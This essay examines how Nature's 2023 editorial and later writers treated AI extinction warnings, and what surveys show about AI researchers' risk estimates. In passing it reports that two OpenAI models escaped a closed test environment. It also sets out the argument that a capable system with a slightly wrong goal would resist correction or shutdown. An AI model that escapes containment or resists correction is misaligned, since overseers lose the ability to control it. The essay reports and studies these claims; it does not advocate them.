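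Davila Montenegro wants editors to say in the opening paragraphs whether an alarming claim rests on a laboratory result, an expert's forecast or a hypothetical scenario, and to keep words like "could" in headlines. Editors should also disclose the interests of whoever gives the warning, Davila Montenegro argues, but not treat those interests as proof of insincerity. Nature's editors broke that last rule in 2023 when they compared the idea of extinction to a magician's trick. Davila Montenegro also calls it careless to declare AI harmless because it has no feelings, since safety depends on how a system behaves.

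### What Nature had already printed

In April 2026, months before Coxon resigned, Nature ran a news feature by Elizabeth Gibney headlined "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" The 2023 editorial had not addressed whether such warnings were realistic. The feature does not commit the editors to an answer, but they probably would not have given the question so much space if they thought people should stop asking it.

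Two articles by outside contributors that year dealt with AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, and their subtitle adds that "the evidence is clear". PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, classifies the five-page article as news, but it is better read as signed opinion because its four authors argue a case. Their conclusion is in tension with the journal's December 2025 editorial on China, in which the editors wrote that AI models do not fully understand the world.

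If Chen and colleagues are right, AI has already reached the human level that the 2023 debate treated as distant, and humanity is still here. That doesn't show that human-level AI is survivable, because in I. J. Good's scenario the danger only begins at that level, and Coxon's warning was about self-improving superintelligence. The article's claim is a bigger problem for people who dismissed the warnings because they thought machines were nowhere near human intelligence.

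*Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026) appeared online on 21 August and also seems to be signed opinion. Its headline closely resembles that of the 2023 editorial, but while Nature's editors wanted an end to talk about doomsday, this article objects to the race to replace people. It proposes "pro-worker" AI, meaning tools that amplify human expertise and expand opportunity.

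That proposal might appeal to people who fear extinction, because a company that built only such tools would not be racing towards superintelligence. The advice about talking is less helpful to them, because companies can keep building AGI whether or not anyone else discusses it, and a government that wants to limit AGI has to be able to name it.

All three articles came out before the September warnings, and their conclusions differ. A reader could cite Nature for the view that AGI is here or for the view that people should stop discussing it, but neither citation would show what the editors think.

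### A former Nature editor on the industry's story

The clearest successor to Nature's 2023 editorial came from outside the journal, in two essays against the new warnings by Philip Ball, a science writer and former Nature editor. He no longer speaks for Nature, but his reasoning is similar enough to the editorial's to show how the argument has developed.

The earlier essay, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), appeared in The New World six days after Coxon resigned. According to the summary beneath the headline, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them "less reliable commentators, not more".

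In October Ball gave a fuller account in the magazine Prospect. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* begins with two oddities: a junior researcher had set off the panic, and neither the researcher nor Hubinger had said anything new. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Stephen Hawking regularly warned of the danger, and in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ball is dismayed that hardly anyone asked where the claims came from, because people assumed that those who make the technology know best.

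Ball's explanation is that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. It drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and benefited from a political culture that is poor at questioning scientists and technologists. Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and the danger became part of the myth, since only a genius could make something so dangerous. Together with the belief that technical progress is inevitable, this myth leaves the public with no other story. He says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

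Much of this was already in Nature's 2023 editorial. Amba Kak complained there that industry leaders were deciding who counts as an expert, and Ball similarly quotes Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". But the editorial mainly argued that doomsday talk encouraged an arms race and weakened the case for regulation, while Ball's essay in Prospect is mainly about where the talk came from. The editorial's comparison to a magician also implies that the speakers know they are misleading people, whereas Ball thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth.

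The change makes the argument harder to refute by showing that the people giving the warnings are sincere. It also makes the argument less useful for deciding what to do, since a story can benefit the people who tell it and still be true. For example, tobacco companies' rivals would have gained from telling people the truth that smoking causes cancer. To show that the extinction warnings are mistaken, Ball would need to find a flaw in the argument that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would resist correction, or show that the people making it would believe it whatever the evidence. He also sets probabilities aside, which leaves him open to Price and Connelly's objection that dismissing so large a danger requires near-certainty.

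Ball's own examples also count against the idea that the industry imposed the story. Bostrom is a philosopher, Hawking was a physicist, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a non-profit whose leaders don't want anyone to build superintelligence. Good had made the argument in 1965, decades before today's AI companies existed. Ball can fairly answer that he is describing how the industry took over an older story and made it dominant. That is believable, but how the story became dominant has little bearing on whether it is right.

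The point about failed predictions applies to critics too. People in AI have promised things that did not arrive on time, but some critics' forecasts, including Mittelstadt and Wachter's, have also aged badly. This poor record on both sides is a reason for wide uncertainty, which is uncomfortable when one possible outcome is extinction.

### Warnings from people who leave

The obvious reply to Ball is that some of these warnings accused the companies themselves. Coxon criticised both of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in that the risk might be to civilisation itself, and that Anthropic understood the risk but raced anyway because it did not trust others to be responsible. According to *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), he left about two months before his Anthropic shares were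 due to vest and gave up the unvested part. He said he therefore had no reason to talk up the company's value.

Fortune (2026) counts his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of these companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

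But many of the people giving warnings still worked at AI companies, and Christiano was joining one. The July signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Hubinger still led a team at Anthropic, as did Samuel Marks, who wrote that developers think their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a value that might reach $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either calculated fear marketing or a terrible blunder.

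Hubinger's statement that Anthropic did not know how to control its product would be peculiar marketing. A company that wanted to profit from fear would presumably say that its product is dangerously powerful and that it alone knows how to control it. Investors may overlook a statement like Hubinger's, but it is hard to see why a sales department would want it.

The Huxiu article also lists reasons that worried researchers give for staying at their companies. They think they can do more good inside, and that their own company is more careful than its competitors. If it withdrew, they argue, more reckless people would control the technology. These reasons may be sincere, but they are also convenient for people with well-paid jobs. Ball has a point here, because a belief that lets people keep building a technology they fear deserves suspicion.

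The resignations are therefore stronger evidence against Nature's 2023 argument than against Ball's. A person who gives up money to issue a warning is probably not performing a trick. But Coxon could be sincere and still have absorbed a mistaken belief from his colleagues, and in his most widely quoted sentence he reports what they believe.

Even on Ball's view, an unreliable warning should not reassure anyone. A reader might start with a 10% probability that the danger is real. If insiders would give these warnings just as readily whether or not it was real, the reader should stay at 10%. If they are three times as likely to give them when the danger is real, the reader should move to 25%. Ball's criticism can justify an estimate closer to 10%, but not one below it, because the industry's self-interest is no reason to think the danger is unreal.

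Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, makes a different complaint, that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. This is a fair criticism of Coxon's posts but less fair of the wider group, since the July letter made a specific request and Amodei outlined a plan for companies and governments. The Huxiu article suggests that the public focus on verifiable arrangements rather than the warnings, such as access for independent evaluators, safe ways for employees to report problems, and a pause in development when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Nature's editors had asked for outside verification in 2023, but not for such a pause.

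## What AI researchers believe, and whether editorials influenced them

No study found so far isolates the effect of a journal's editorial on researchers' views of existential risk. Existing surveys suggest that most AI researchers give extinction a small but real probability, that few name it as their main worry, and that Nature's June 2023 editorial changed these opinions little, if at all. The editorial could still have affected whether researchers see existential risk as a respectable subject to study, fund and publish on, because people can think a danger unlikely and still respect colleagues who work on it.

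### How an editorial could matter

Editors can influence who counts as an expert. Sociologists call this boundary work, a term Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983 for scientists' efforts to protect their authority by separating science from other activities. Amba Kak accused industry leaders of something similar in 2023, but Nature's editors did boundary work too when they described the people dominating the debate as executives and technologists without mentioning that some were professors. If this had worked, committees and journalists would have consulted those people less after June 2023, and other scientists would have come to see extinction as a subject outside science.

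An editorial is also a hint about what a journal's editors want to publish. A young researcher who reads that stories about extinction are unconstructive may send a paper on loss of control to another journal, or present it as a paper on reliability. If researchers did this, submissions on the subject would have fallen at Nature and its sister journals compared with other publishers.

Officials and funders can cite an editorial to justify a choice they would otherwise have to defend on their own. Such citations would appear in the footnotes of grant calls, parliamentary reports and strategy papers.

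The hardest effect to observe is a change in what researchers are willing to say publicly. Once Nature's editors have called the warnings fearmongering, a sceptic can safely say the same, and a worried researcher may decide to keep quiet. Public statements would then change even though answers to anonymous surveys stayed the same.

### Five per cent and three per cent

People on both sides cite surveys of AI researchers. Those who fear extinction usually cite one that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023, less than four months after Nature's editorial. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly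 permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

The 10% median came from the question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Another randomly chosen group, asked about the same outcome from all the ways AI could cause it, gave a median of 5%, though the outcome can't be less likely from all causes than from one of them. Respondents evidently didn't calculate their answers, and 5% probably means something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

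Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey's speculative questions and of funding links to effective altruism. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and they may have been more worried than those who didn't. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The second point is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but it doesn't show that the people who never replied would have said the same.

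Those who think extinction gets too much attention cite a University College London (UCL) survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, which is the source of the often-quoted 3%.

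O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses to 4.3% of the UCL survey's invitations. The 7.6% response rate they give counts everyone who started the survey.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team categorised the answers. Separate categories covered "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is more than malicious use alone, but malicious use also has related categories. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use, so worries about how people use AI were still much more common than worries about losing control of it.

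Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because asking researchers for their greatest worry doesn't show what else worries them. Suppose that 100 researchers all consider a flood of misinformation certain and extinction 5% likely, and all worry more about misinformation. AI Impacts would correctly report a median extinction risk of 5%, and UCL would correctly report that none of them is most worried about extinction.

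In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information came top, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When the developments were ranked by extreme concern alone, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh, below biased systems that make injustice worse. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5%, but as a group they ranked several present harms above such a catastrophe.

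Huw Price's reasoning implies that they shouldn't have, but few people rank their worries by multiplying each danger's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. Some respondents may have expected the danger only after 30 years, and others may not have fully believed their own estimates.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a panel of 272 experts, also separates worry from severity. Each expert picked the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks led, picked by 26.8% of experts, only about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a worry but twentieth in severity. Part of the difference may be that only specialists in a risk rated its severity, while every expert could name it as a worry.

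### Respectable, even to doubters

Questions about probability and worry don't directly measure whether researchers consider AI risk a legitimate concern for their profession, but a smaller survey comes closer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if nearly everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

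Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of almost any goal to make a system resist being switched off. Experts who understood the concept were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the cause could easily run the other way, since people who already take a danger seriously are more likely to read about it.

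Some researchers had this concern before any of the 2023 warnings. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Universities were slower to welcome people who worked on the problem. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics regarded them as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, says they were viewed with suspicion, like someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to one leading training programme have grown about twentyfold in three years. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of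 the largest funders of AI safety.) This growth is the opposite of what one would expect if Nature's editors had pushed the subject out of respectable science, though they may have slowed it.

The safety community had also built its own institutions, which made it less dependent on journals. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, lists career advice and research papers among them, in addition to the forums, forecasts and prizes that Ahmed described at Stanford. Coefficient Giving alone has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. A researcher with a grant from such a donor and an audience on a forum can ignore an editorial in Nature. But as Transformer points out, the community gave up the trust that comes with universities and peer review, so its independence from journals may have limited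 its legitimacy.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, fear that linking AI safety too closely to existential risk will put off researchers who work on safety for other reasons. The link could also mislead the public about what the field does and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. Their review of 383 papers found that most dealt with practical faults in current systems, especially problems with noisy or unusual data. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work on aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

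Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favours this conclusion. They searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and left out the forums where much of the thinking about extinction appears, though they acknowledge both limits. Their search words, such as "safe", "robust" and "align", also catch many papers about classifying blurry images. The three drawbacks are predictions about how people will react, which a review of papers can't test. The fear of exclusion is still reasonable, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want a broad field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search on 1 November 2023, four months after Nature's editorial, which was too soon for the editorial to have affected much of what they read.

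By November 2026, the question of extinction had moved from the margins into mainstream scientific debate, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). For this study, researchers asked 241 language models one of the AI Impacts questions, and the models' typical answer was twice the human median. The models learned from what people have written, so they are not an independent authority on the danger.

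### Before and after June 2023

AI Impacts ran almost the same survey in summer 2022 and in October 2023, so the two fall on either side of Nature's editorial.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of such an outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
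| Respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The falls in the second and third rows are too large to be sampling error alone, but they look more like a shift away from extreme answers in 2023 than an effect of the editorial. The mean probability of extremely *good* outcomes also fell, and an attack on doomsday talk gives nobody a reason to expect less from AI. The 2023 respondents also came from six conferences and journals instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found that the new groups held similar opinions to the old ones.

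The size of the fall is also a problem for this explanation. For the editorial alone to lower the mean from 14% to 9%, more than a third of researchers would have had to read it and cut their estimates from the average to zero. Fewer readers would have been enough if they had persuaded colleagues, but that would be a lot of influence for a two-page article to have within four months.

The same months also brought ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, any of which could have changed researchers' opinions more than the editorials did. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they moved that date up to 2047. Yet their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can stay the same while individual answers change. If those events did not visibly raise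 researchers' estimates of the risk, it would be surprising if Nature's editors had lowered them.

Yoshua Bengio's change of mind suggests that reading about the dangers of AI has little effect without experience. He told Aventine (2026) that he had read a good deal about them over the years but "didn't take it seriously". He changed his mind about two and a half months after ChatGPT arrived, when he realised that machines had mastered language much sooner than anybody expected. He was also thinking about his children. His change of mind came months before Nature's editorial and before either of the famous statements he signed.

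Later events make it even harder to find an effect. Science published the paper by Bengio and colleagues a month before UCL sent out its survey. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in October 2024, which gave his warnings authority that no editorial could take away. The warnings of September 2026 followed. No survey of AI researchers taken since then has turned up, so their views may now be very different from those of 2023 and 2024.

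### Who cites the editorial

A few scholarly works show how people use Nature's editorial, but they don't come from a systematic search, so they can't show how common each use is. Price and Connelly quote it to rebut it, and Price does so again in his own paper, calling it a "particularly stark example" of careless dismissal. Swoboda and colleagues, who are mainly philosophers, also dispute it. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi cite it as a source for the distraction claim, which they set out to test.

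In three of these four works the authors argue against the editorial, and in the fourth they test one of its claims, so a high citation count would be poor evidence that the editors persuaded anyone. None of the four is a technical paper by machine-learning researchers. The clearest approving use is still the AI Now Institute's repost. No grant call or law citing the editorial has been found, though a proper search would have to cover thousands of documents in many languages.

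The reference list of Swoboda and colleagues also shows that readers could have met the same view in many other places. On 12 June 2023, two weeks before Nature's editorial, MIT Technology Review published an article headlined "It's time to talk about the real AI risks", which was almost the same as Nature's print headline. An AI researcher who held this opinion by the autumn could have got it from either publication, or from a colleague who had held it for years.

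There is also little sign that the editorial discouraged authors. Nature printed Price and Connelly's letter within four months, and in January 2026 it published the study of a language model trained to write unreliable code. Its sister journal published Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's plea for less emphasis on extinction, a position closer to the editors' own. None of this shows what authors chose not to submit. But AI researchers mostly publish at conferences and post their papers online first, so a hint from Nature's editors would matter less to them than to biologists or physicists. If the editorial affected how legitimate the concern seemed at all, it more likely did so among scientists in those other fields, whom none of these surveys covered.

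### How to test for an effect

A few existing studies have parts of the design needed to test whether editorials influenced AI researchers. Zhang's experiment isolated the effect of a real editorial decision, Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden, but it studied the public and concerned an election. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and found no statistically significant change in their views. Only 87 people reached that part of the study, about 22 for each text, so it could reliably detect only a large effect. None of the four texts was dismissive of existential risk from AI.

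Surveying people before and after an event provides even weaker evidence. Among 89 attendees at a public event at Harvard, the share who strongly agreed with the extinction statement rose from 73% to 85%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But 93% had agreed at least somewhat before the event began, and there was no comparison group. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are also not representative of other people.

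A better experiment would randomly divide AI researchers into four groups. The first would read the 2023 editorial under Nature's name, and the second would read the same text credited to an unknown blog. The third would read Price and Connelly's letter under Nature's name, and the fourth would read a Nature editorial about something else. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of the journal's name, and the difference between the second and fourth would show the effect of the argument without that name.

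The researchers should estimate the probability of extinction, and also say whether they would fund a given proposal on loss of control and whether they would advise a doctoral student to work on the subject. Half of each group could answer anonymously and half under their own names, to test whether an editorial makes it easier for people to speak openly or to stay silent. A second round three months later would show whether any effect lasted.

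The experiment would need about 390 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation). At the response rate AI Impacts achieved, researchers would have to send about 10,500 invitations, roughly half as many as AI Impacts sent in 2023. At UCL's rate, they would have to send about 37,000. The main difficulty is that some participants will have already read the 2023 editorial, so it would be better to test a new editorial just before it is published.

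Even a perfect version would miss decisions that people make in groups, such as which papers reviewers accept. To study those decisions, someone would need the submission records of several publishers from before and after June 2023. Only the publishers have these records. If, for example, papers on loss of control had risen by 40% at other publishers but only 10% at Nature's journals, the 30-point difference might be due to the editorial.
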